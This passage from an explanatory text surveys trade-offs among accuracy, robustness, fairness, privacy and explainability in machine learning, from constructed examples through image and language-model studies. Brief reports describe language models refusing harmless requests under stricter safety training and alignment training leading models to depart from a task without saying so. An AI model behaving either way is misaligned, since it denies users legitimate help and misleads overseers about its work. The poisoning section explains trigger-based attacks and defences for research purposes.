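Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. A model trained for accuracy will use that average.

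An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move each weak feature against the label and turn its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then matches the label only 0.1 percent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time, with or without this attack.

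The weak features are examples of **non-robust features**, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof depends on the attack giving the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked case whose strong feature is correct therefore looks just like an ordinary case whose strong feature is wrong. In both, the strong feature points to one label and the weak features point to the other, and the model's prediction can match only one of them.

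Let $b$ be the share of these conflicts in which the model follows the strong feature. In ordinary data, conflicts make up $1-p$ of cases and following the strong feature is a mistake, so $(1-p)\,b$ is at most $\delta$. Under attack, conflicts make up $p$ of cases and following the strong feature is correct. If the model follows both kinds of feature whenever they agree, its robust accuracy is $pb$, which is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$. Predicting the opposite of what both indicate would sometimes be correct under attack, but too rarely to make up for the extra mistakes on ordinary data.

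With $p=0.95$, the limits are as follows.

| Conflicts in which the model follows the strong feature | Highest standard accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Raising standard accuracy from 95 to 99 percent thus lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 percentage points. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

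Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified 92.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, but none when an attacker could change each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9 percent and lowered standard accuracy to 79.6 percent. With a limit of 2 steps, it raised robust accuracy from 1.0 to 69.9 percent and lowered standard accuracy only to 89.6 percent.

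Adversarial training, which trains a model against small alterations to its inputs, did not always reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it raised robust accuracy from 29.5 to 95.1 percent and left standard accuracy at about 99.3 percent. When training examples were scarce, it even improved standard accuracy.

### Whether better training could remove the conflict

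Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes don't overlap in the way the constructed example requires. In four image collections, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, while attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by at most 0.031. After the researchers set aside a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, the smallest distance in all four collections was at least three times the usual attack limit.

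They then prove that, with such a gap, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106.

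The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. Building it would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a finite collection cannot rule out that images from different classes lie closer together elsewhere. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training for robustness still lowered standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 percent standard and zero robust accuracy, while the most robust method in their main comparison gave 84.5 percent standard and 48.6 percent robust accuracy.

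One of their experiments suggests that training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a form of adversarial training on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 91.9 to 94.1 percent, and robust accuracy rose from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on unaltered photographs, at 96.7 percent.

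Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from non-robust features and would lose that accuracy under robust training. The main disagreement between the two papers is therefore whether the loss is permanent.

The separation proof is of little help to the lender, because Ana might repay while another applicant with exactly the same figures defaults. The distance between the two classes would then be zero.

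### Ten pairs of principles

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is one of many. Cresswell reviewed every pair among five properties of trustworthy AI for ways that work on either one could harm the other. The properties are fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how sure a model is. For the last of these, Cresswell concentrated on prediction sets, the answers with several possible labels described earlier. Developers calibrate these sets on held-back cases so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, known as coverage.

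| Pair | Harm from improving the first | Harm from improving the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | Developers must collect sensitive group data | Accuracy can fall most for small groups |
| Fairness and robustness | Some groups can become easier to attack | Accuracy gaps between classes can grow |
| Fairness and explainability | Rebalanced data can distort the importance of inputs | Explanations can be less faithful for some groups |
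| Fairness and uncertainty | Equal coverage requires larger sets | Groups with smaller sets benefit more |
| Privacy and robustness | Models can become easier to attack | Membership inference can become easier |
| Privacy and explainability | Noise can make explanations less faithful | Explanations can reveal training records |
| Privacy and uncertainty | Sets must grow to keep their coverage | Sets can reveal training records |
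| Robustness and explainability | Outside images, explanations can become less faithful | Attackers can alter explanations without altering decisions |
| Robustness and uncertainty | Sets can grow even for unaltered inputs | Attacks can make sets miss the truth |
| Explainability and uncertainty | Explanations add an uncertainty that users overlook | Sets are harder to explain than single answers |

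DP-SGD can harm fairness because clipping weakens the influence of loans whose outcomes the model predicts badly, as in the earlier batch of four. If the model predicts poorly for a small group, clipping affects that group's loans more often. The group then has less influence on training, which makes the model's predictions for it even worse.

Cresswell illustrates the danger with a fictional bank whose new credit card model passes its reviews for fairness, robustness and explainability. The privacy team then asks for stronger protection, so the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD. The bank deploys it without repeating the fairness review and discovers months later that the model heavily disadvantages women. Cresswell recommends measuring every property again after a change intended to improve one of them.

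Trying to make prediction sets fair can cause unfairness. Suppose a model's sets contain the correct label for 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another. To raise the second figure, the developers have to add labels to that group's sets. But people make better decisions with smaller sets, so equal coverage can lead to worse decisions for the second group.

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions, so the review shows that they are possible for every pair of principles, but not how common or large they are. Carefully chosen interventions can also improve fairness and robustness together, and findings conflict on whether DP-SGD makes models easier to attack. Some fairness interventions protect against ordinary membership inference but increase the risk from attackers who take a person's group into account.

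Caution is also needed because the formal definitions are imperfect stand-ins for the values behind them. Robust accuracy, for example, counts forgeries that would get an applicant refused as well as those that would get one approved. Counting only the second kind might remove part of the conflict with accuracy without exposing the lender to more fraud. A poor definition can also hide a conflict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to pixels are only a small part of what an attacker could do, so a model that does well on the standard test may still be easy to fool.

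### The causal proposal

Binkyte and colleagues think that many conflicts arise because developers suppress too much. For example, a fairness constraint that removes every link between age and loan approval also removes legitimate ones. Developers can see from past data that two things go together, but they generally can't tell which links are legitimate or lasting. Binkyte and colleagues therefore propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If older borrowers have more secure incomes because they have been in their jobs longer, the lender could keep that path from age to the decision and block the others.

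To illustrate the proposal, the researchers simulated 6,000 patients in three hospitals and predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. In the simulation, a patient's age group affects laboratory results, which the model may legitimately use, and type of insurance, which the researchers treat as an unfair proxy for age. Laboratory results, insurance and each hospital's policies all influence readmission. Each hospital's measuring equipment also leaves traces in the data, but these don't influence readmission.

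The study compared five methods. The first used all the patient data, the second added noise to every input for privacy, and the third penalized differences between age groups. The fourth used partial causal knowledge by training on data from additional simulated hospitals and on copies of patient records with altered insurance. The fifth, the full causal method, used the causal graph to select only two inputs, the laboratory results and the hospital.

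The full causal method performed best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but the partial one was more robust when tested on a hospital left out of training. The fairness penalty made predictions almost independent of insurance, but weakened the legitimate path through laboratory results and made the model rely more on the equipment traces. Adding noise to everything reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from other data.

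The comparison favors the causal method in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. The method had the correct graph because the researchers had used that graph to generate the data. Its explainability score was perfect by definition, since the score measured reliance on the inputs permitted under the graph. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so removing that input improved both. Only the full causal method received the hospital as a direct input, which probably helped make it the most accurate even though it did not use insurance.

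Outside a simulation, the correct causal graph is often unknown. The lender may not know whether long service prevents default or just accompanies some other advantage, and a wrong graph could lead it to suppress a useful signal or keep an unfair one. Training on varied environments requires less knowledge, but it fails if every environment contains the same misleading pattern. For example, a lender with ten years of loan data that include no recession can't tell from those data which patterns would hold in one.

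Even a correct causal graph leaves some disagreements unresolved. Age might affect the risk of default, and people could still consider it wrong to charge borrowers more because of their age. Binkyte and colleagues accept that causal knowledge only clarifies the source of such a conflict.

### Privacy training and false statements

Researchers can test the argument directly in language models by training for one property and measuring another. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi et al., 2026) examines whether differential privacy leads to more hallucinations, meaning false information in a model's output. The stability argument predicts some loss of knowledge, since a rare fact may appear in only one or two training records.

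They took GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose training data ended in 2020, and trained it further on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 355 were on science and AI topics that GPT-J had not seen, and the other 20,000 were a random sample. The model then wrote an article on each of the 355 topics from the title alone. An automated checker split each result into claims and compared them with the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims the checker accepted. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy.

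| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before the further training | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Trained without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Trained with $\epsilon=16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Trained with $\epsilon=8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Non-private training added about four or five points on both sets of topics, and making the training private removed most or all of that gain. The differences between the private and non-private models were statistically significant except at $\epsilon=16$ on AI topics. There was no significant difference on articles that GPT-J had already seen in its original training, so private training interfered with learning new facts but did not erase old ones.

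Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. Where the automated scores were high, they rated 43 percent of the private model's claims correct, compared with 51 percent of the non-private model's. Where the scores were low, the figures were 17 and 18 percent.

An ordinary test could easily have missed the problem. On science topics, the privately trained model often had lower perplexity, a standard measure on which lower scores mean better text prediction, even though it made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes the model more likely to pick a wrong one.

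The gap was larger for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, at $\epsilon=2$. On science topics, the checker accepted 39.5 percent of its claims, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates all the science articles. Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in ways other than privacy. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's mix of training data, scored 50.3 percent, but it has twice as many parameters, so neither comparison fully isolates the effect of privacy.

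The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to find out how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise, at $\epsilon=13$ and below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

The stability argument does not fully explain that last result. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so a model could in principle still learn a fact repeated in 60 records. The damage to common facts seems to come from the training method, which adds noise to everything the model learns. Better methods may therefore remove some of the conflict, as they may for robust image classifiers.

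### Other side effects in language models

Privacy can also mean that a model refuses to reveal personal information. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, scored models on how often they responded appropriately to sensitive questions about privacy and fairness. Fine-tuning all the parameters of Qwen2-7B raised its privacy score from 74 to 79 percent but lowered its fairness score from 67 to 54 percent. Mistral and Vicuna, two other open models, showed the same pattern. Both scores fell for Llama 2, which looks more like general damage than a trade-off.

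Qian and colleagues suspected that the same parts of a network handled questions about both fairness and privacy, so that training for one disturbed the other. They estimated how much each weight mattered for fairness and for privacy, then set those that mattered for both to zero, except weights important to the model's general abilities. Both scores rose in all four models without further training. Qwen2 reached 75 percent for fairness and 84 percent for privacy. However, fine-tuning had improved privacy more for Mistral and Vicuna.

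Training models on general human preferences also often has side effects. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured its effect on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and found that it often made one of these worse. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training can lead models to depart from a task without saying so. Telling a model to be faithful is not a simple fix, because the instruction can also prevent it from openly stating its disagreement while doing the task as asked.

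Improving one principle can damage another even when the model is not retrained. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) tested methods that change a model's instructions, internal signals or output while it is running. No combination of these methods made models safer, more truthful and less biased all at once without side effects. Some side effects were helpful, though. For example, one method designed to make models more truthful often made them safer too.

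Other results suggest that some properties are largely unrelated. *aiXamine* (2026) compared more than 120 language models on 46 tests and found that their privacy scores were nearly unrelated to their scores on other properties. However, models with stricter safety tended to refuse more harmless requests. Because the study compared finished models that differ in many ways, it can't show how training one of them for better privacy would affect its other properties.

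A later round of training doesn't always undo an earlier one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models that carry out tasks with tools kept their safety gains when they were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. Previous studies had mostly found that further training weakens a model's safety.

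## Fairness and resistance to attack

Most experiments on whether resistance to attack makes a model less fair compare classes, not groups of people. A class is an answer a model can give, such as "cat", "car" or "will default". A group is a set of people who share a trait such as sex or age, and its members can belong to any class. The lender's model could be wrong about far more defaulters than repayers and still treat men and women alike.

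The two kinds of gap are related, though. In the earlier example of two groups of applicants, equalized odds held exactly, but the model was less accurate for the second group because a larger share of that group defaulted, and the model misjudged defaulters more often than other applicants. If training makes a model worse at recognizing one class, the groups with the largest share of members in that class lose the most accuracy.

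### Why adversarial training widens class gaps

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with and without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has as many cats as cars, so a shortage of examples can't explain a difference in results between the two.

| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 88.7% | 98.2% |
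| Accuracy, adversarial training | 65.2% | 93.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ordinary training | 0% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3% | 65.7% |

On unaltered photographs, the gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. (Elsewhere the paper puts the adversarially trained network's accuracy on cats up to two points higher.)

Adversarial training makes the whole network less accurate, and perhaps any weaker network does worst on the hardest classes. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues constructed a problem in which average accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a model sees each photograph as a single number $x$, with

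$$x\mid\text{car}\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad x\mid\text{cat}\sim\mathcal N(4,2^2)$$

Cars and cats are equally common, but the cats are more spread out. The model classifies an example as a cat if its value is above a cutoff. (The original version has many features, but the best linear model weights them equally, which amounts to using one number.) The cutoff with the fewest errors is 1.66, where the two distributions are equally dense. At that cutoff, the model misclassifies 4.8 percent of cars and 12.1 percent of cats.

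If an attacker can move any number up or down by 0.5, they can fool the model about cars between 1.16 and 1.66 and cats between 1.66 and 2.16. Because the cars lie closer together, their density at 1.16 is about 1.6 times that of the cats at 2.16. Raising the cutoff therefore protects more cars than it exposes cats, and the cutoff with the fewest errors under attack is 1.92. With that cutoff, the model misclassifies about 2.8 percent of cars and 14.9 percent of cats in unaltered photographs. The average error rises only from 8.5 to 8.8 percent, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points.

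Xu and colleagues prove that the gap grows in this way whenever one class is more spread out than the other and the attack is too weak to make their centers meet. The proof doesn't fully explain the results on real photographs, because cars lost accuracy there too.

Many networks classify cats poorly. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, point out that networks under attack mostly confuse cats with other animals, such as dogs, birds and deer, which resemble cats more than trucks do. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 17 publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10, using a lower bound on how much an image must change before the model's answer changes. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four.

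Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, but the conclusion depends on their measure of inequality. They subtract the lowest class score from the highest, and that difference tends to grow when all the scores grow. Their second measure, which divides by the average score, is mostly lower for the more robust models. In the model with the highest average, even the weakest class scored 0.335, above the average score of nine of the other 16 models. Its cat class was less robust than its car class, but more robust than most classes in many other models.

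### Raising the weakest class

The simplest remedies are to give the weak classes more weight in training or to train on larger alterations of their images. When Xu and colleagues did both, robust accuracy on the weakest class of CIFAR-10 rose from 17.3 to 30.5 percent. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 43.6 to 47.3 percent, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 1.5 points. Zhi and colleagues tested the same method with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and found a smaller gain for the weakest class. Its robust accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.4 percent, while the average fell from 47.0 to 46.1 percent.

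Zhi and colleagues replaced hand-set weights with a formula. If $R$ stands for the loss of each class under attack, training minimizes

$$\bar R+\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over classes and $\eta$ sets how much inequality matters. With two classes whose losses are 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so at $\eta=0.25$ the total is 2.5. Giving the weaker class 75 percent of the weight would produce the same total. The weights therefore follow from the losses and change with them as training goes on.

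Reweighting relies on the training data to identify the weak classes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the weakest class on training images could differ from the weakest on test images, and that two reweighting methods made this mismatch worse. They instead penalized one number that summarizes how often the model confuses each class with each other class under attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained a small network to copy the probabilities of a larger, robust one. They made the larger network's probabilities more decisive for classes that were hard for the small network and less decisive for easy ones.

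The table uses CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack to compare each method with similar training that ignores gaps between classes. Jin and colleagues tried two settings, and the table shows the one that did better on the weakest class.

| Method | Compared with | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% |
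| Jin and colleagues | A stronger version of TRADES | 56.2% → 54.5% | 25.8% → 37.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | A larger network trained with a million generated images | 63.3% → 62.7% | 35.1% → 39.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Copying a larger network without the adjustment | 51.3% → 50.3% | 25.5% → 31.0% |

These methods raised robust accuracy on the weakest class by 4 to 14 points and lowered average robust accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Some also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the method from Zhi and colleagues reduced it by 3.2 points. Even in the best result, an attacker can still fool the model on about 61 percent of photographs in the weakest class.

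Average accuracy and accuracy on the weakest class both improved only when the starting model was plain TRADES. The stronger starting models lost a little average accuracy, which suggests that joint gains are easier when the original training left room for improvement. Xu and colleagues had a similar result on photographs of house numbers. Their combined method raised average accuracy from 90.6 to 92.3 percent on unaltered photographs and from 53.6 to 56.1 percent under attack, and accuracy on the weakest class rose in both cases.

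The gains nearly disappear when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, Zhi and colleagues raised accuracy on the weakest class from 1 to 2 percent, or one more photograph out of a hundred. Zhao and colleagues raised the average accuracy on the ten weakest classes, a steadier measure, from 3.7 to 5.6 percent.

### How a fairness constraint can help an attacker

Adversarial training moves the cutoff away from the class whose members lie closest together. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fairness constraint requiring equal error rates can move it the opposite way. The paper's theory uses the same kind of two-class problem. With the cars and cats above, error rates are equal at a cutoff of 1.33.

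| | Fewest errors | Fewest errors under attack | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Error on cars | 4.8% | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| Error on cats | 12.1% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| Error on cars under attack | 12.3% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Error on cats under attack | 17.9% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Average error under attack | 15.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Tran and colleagues prove that the equal-error cutoff is closer to the data, on average, than any other cutoff between the two centers. In this example, if the classes are equally common and have equal error rates, as many cars lie above the cutoff as cats lie below it, so half of all the photographs are on each side. That makes the cutoff the median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to the data. More photographs then lie within the attacker's reach.

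Under attack, the error on cars rises from 12.3 to 20.2 percent, while the error on cats falls. A constraint that equalizes ordinary errors can therefore leave a different class more vulnerable to attack, which an average would not reveal.

Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict ethnicity from photographs of faces, while stressing that such tasks raise deep ethical concerns. Penalizing differences in loss between ethnicities brought the networks' decision boundaries closer to the photographs. The share of photographs that a network classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it rose by up to 9 percent. Capping the loss of each photograph reduced this side effect, because badly misclassified photographs far from the boundary then pulled it less strongly towards them.

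Although this experiment used photographs of people, the groups were the classes that the network had to predict. The lender's groups are not the classes it predicts, so the argument about the median doesn't apply. A fairness constraint could still make fraud easier if it moved the cutoff to a level of risk where many applicants cluster, since more of them could then change the decision with a small lie. It could also make fraud harder by moving the cutoff to a level where there are few applicants.

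### Rare records and poisoned records

Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Suppose a fraudster slips 100 fake loans into the lender's 10,000 records, which include 50 farmers. Both the fakes and the farmers are hard for the model to predict. A method that helps farmers by giving extra weight to hard cases may also give extra weight to the fakes, and a defense that removes unusual records may remove the farmers' records.

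In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities on photographs. Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, and its smallest group is water birds on a land background. CelebA contains 162,770 training images of faces, which the model sorts into blond and not blond, and its smallest group is blond men. In the main attack, the researchers poisoned 1 percent of the training set with images that had a wrong label and a trigger pattern. If the attack succeeds, adding the pattern to an image that the trained model would otherwise classify correctly makes the model misclassify it.

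Just Train Twice is a method for helping small groups without knowing who belongs to them. It trains one model, notes which training images that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra copies of those images. The researchers compared the normal method with a version in which they stopped it from copying any poisoned image.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned images copied | 98.5% | 99.9% |
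| Share of the smallest group copied | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| Share of well-represented groups copied | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Attack success, normal operation | 20.4% | 97.7% |
| Attack success, no poisoned images copied | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The poisoned images were in the training data in both versions, so the extra copies account for nearly all of the attack's success. A second method, which looks for small clusters instead of errors, had the same weakness. The evidence is weaker for an attack that leaves the labels correct and targets only five images. Its success rate rose from 13.3 to 20 percent across three runs, which could come from one extra image in one run.

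Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's loss is even higher on poisoned examples than on genuine rare ones. Suppose the first model gives members of its best-understood group an average probability of 98 percent for the correct one of two labels. If an attacker copies some of these examples and reverses their labels, the model gives the new labels an average probability of only 2 percent. No genuine group has an average that low under the paper's assumptions, so a rule that selects every example with a high loss will select the poisoned ones first.

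In practice, poisoned examples and examples from small groups overlap too much for a common defense to separate them, so a program may not be able to discard the very hardest examples and copy only the next hardest. The defense, EPIc, repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are unlike the others, and it removed poisoned images and images of the smallest group at similar rates. On a tenth of CelebA, it reduced the attack's success to 0.1 percent, but accuracy on the worst-served group was only 40.5 percent. When the researchers prevented EPIc from removing images of small groups, accuracy on the worst-served group was 54.8 percent and the attack still succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was about 94 percent either way, so a test that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the harm.

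These comparisons suggest that a developer can both protect small groups and resist poisoning if it can tell genuine rare records from poisoned ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that combining a defense against poisoning with a method for protecting small groups was not enough. When they made the defense strict enough to stop the attack, it removed so many rare images that the protective method no longer helped. When they relaxed the defense, enough poison remained for the protective method to amplify. A small set of verified records that represents every group might help a defense recognize genuine rare cases. The lender could check its 50 farmers by hand, but only if it already knew to check farmers.

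### Training under a parity budget

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) measures gaps in results between men and women for models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models used Adult, a dataset of 45,222 census records, but did not receive the person's sex as an input. The attacker could change six numerical inputs, including age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

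Their method combines adversarial training with a limit on the difference between the average probabilities that the model gives men and women:

$$(\bar p_{\text{men}}-\bar p_{\text{women}})^2\le\tau$$

They call $\tau$ the budget. At $\tau=0.015$, the averages may differ by up to about 12 percentage points. The budget restricts the probabilities, not the final yes-or-no decisions, so they measured the gap in decisions separately. The table gives their results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, and a positive gap means a higher rate for men.

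| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with $\tau=0.015$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | 78.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 62.8% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Gap in positive decisions, unaltered data | 18.6 points | 18.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Gap in positive decisions, under attack | 24.2 points | 18.9 points | 9.6 points |
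| Gap in true positive rates, under attack | 6.4 points | 9.9 points | −9.8 points |

The attack widened the ordinary model's gap in positive decisions by 5.6 points, although it did not target fairness. Adversarial training prevented about nine-tenths of that increase and left the original gap almost unchanged. Adding the budget roughly halved the gap, and the network remained 8.3 points more accurate under attack than the ordinary model. Robustness and demographic parity therefore both improved, but accuracy on unaltered data fell by four points.

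The last row shows a different effect. Without the budget, the network recognized high-earning men better than high-earning women; with it, the gap was about as large but favored the women. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which is one half of equalized odds. The budget therefore brought the network closer to demographic parity but not to equal opportunity.

Such a reversal can happen because more men than women in the data have high incomes. Suppose 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women do, and a model must give a positive decision to 20 percent of each group. It can identify all the high-earning women but at most two-thirds of the high-earning men. Rivas and Frank prove that perfect demographic parity is compatible with any gap in true positive rates. In the extreme case, if half the applicants in each of two groups would repay, a lender could approve only the repayers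 in one group and only the defaulters in the other, and still approve half of each group.

On unaltered data, the budget reduced the network's true positive rate for men by 11.2 points and raised it for women by 6.2. Most of the progress towards parity came from giving men fewer positive decisions. Tighter budgets increased both the reversal and the loss of accuracy. At $\tau=0.005$, the network's gap in positive decisions under attack was only 2.9 points, but its true positive rate was 22.5 points higher for women. Rivas and Frank also tested logistic regression, the type of formula the lender uses. At the tightest budget, its balanced accuracy under attack was 59.0 percent, below the 64.1 percent with ordinary training.

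Rivas and Frank repeated each experiment only three times, and the gaps in true positive rates varied between runs by about five points. The direction reversed in 18 of the 24 individual comparisons between the loosest and tightest budgets. An attack that can change someone's age but not their occupation is a poor model of fraud. Rivas and Frank also did not test the budget without adversarial training. The arithmetic behind the reversal involves no attacker, so the budget alone might have produced it.

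## Whether fairness survives a change in the data

Developers measure fairness on past data, as they do accuracy. A model that meets equalized odds or demographic parity on that data may stop meeting it when the data change, even if nobody attacks the model. Whether this happens depends on the fairness criterion and on which part of the distribution has changed.

### When outcome rates change within groups

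In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyze what happens to fairness under label shift applied to each group separately. They let the frequency of the outcome in each group, $P(Y\mid A)$, change, possibly by different amounts, and assume that the distribution of inputs for each outcome in each group, $P(X\mid Y,A)$, stays the same.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to select patients for further tests. In each of two groups, 30 percent of patients have the disease. The model flags 80 percent of the patients who have it and 20 percent of those who don't, so it flags $0.3\times80\%+0.7\times20\%=38$ percent of each group. It therefore satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. Then the disease spreads in one group until half of its patients have it. The data for ill and healthy patients in that group still look the same as before,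 so the model keeps flagging 80 percent of the ill patients and 20 percent of the healthy ones.

| | Unchanged group | Group where the disease spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Patients flagged | 38% | 50% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 63% | 80% |
| Unflagged patients who have the disease | 10% | 20% |

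Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity now fails by 12 points. A patient whom the model does not flag is also twice as likely to be ill in the group where the disease spread as in the other group (last row), a difference that equalized odds does not measure.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that this happens in general. If $\pi$ is a group's base rate (the share of its members with the outcome), the model gives a positive decision to a share

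$$\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{FPR}+\pi\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

of the group, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Each extra point in the base rate adds $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ points to that share, or 0.6 points for the hospital. A more accurate model therefore drifts further from parity.

There are exceptions. Call the groups 0 and 1, and mark the new base rates with a prime. If demographic parity holds before the change, it holds afterwards only if

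$$(\pi_0'-\pi_0)(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_0)=(\pi_1'-\pi_1)(\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_1)$$

A model that flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate meets this condition but is useless. For any other model, the two groups' base rates must change in an exact proportion to each other. For example, if both groups have the same error rates, their base rates must change by the same number of percentage points.

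Elsewhere in the paper, Asiaee and Aryan say that parity also survives if both base rates change by the same factor. That is true only if the groups have equal false positive rates. Suppose the second group had a base rate of 35 percent, a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. The model would flag 38 percent of it, the same share as in the first group. If both base rates doubled, the model would flag 56 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second. To preserve parity, the first group's base rate would have to rise by four percentage points for every three-point rise in the second group's.

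### What it costs to restore parity

Since the error rates do not change, the hospital can calculate the new parity gap before it has any new diagnoses. It needs only the new base rates, which it can estimate from new patients' inputs with the methods for label shift if it knows each patient's group. Asiaee and Aryan use these estimates to correct the predicted risks, then set a separate cutoff for each group so that the groups' shares of positive decisions match.

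They tested this on simulated data in which two groups' base rates, 30 and 50 percent, were swapped. The adjustment to restore demographic parity reduced the gap in positive decisions from 10.6 to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy from 82.7 to 81.0 percent. But it also broke the criterion of equal error rates, which had survived the swap. The gap in error rates (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates) rose from 2.9 to 15.2 points.

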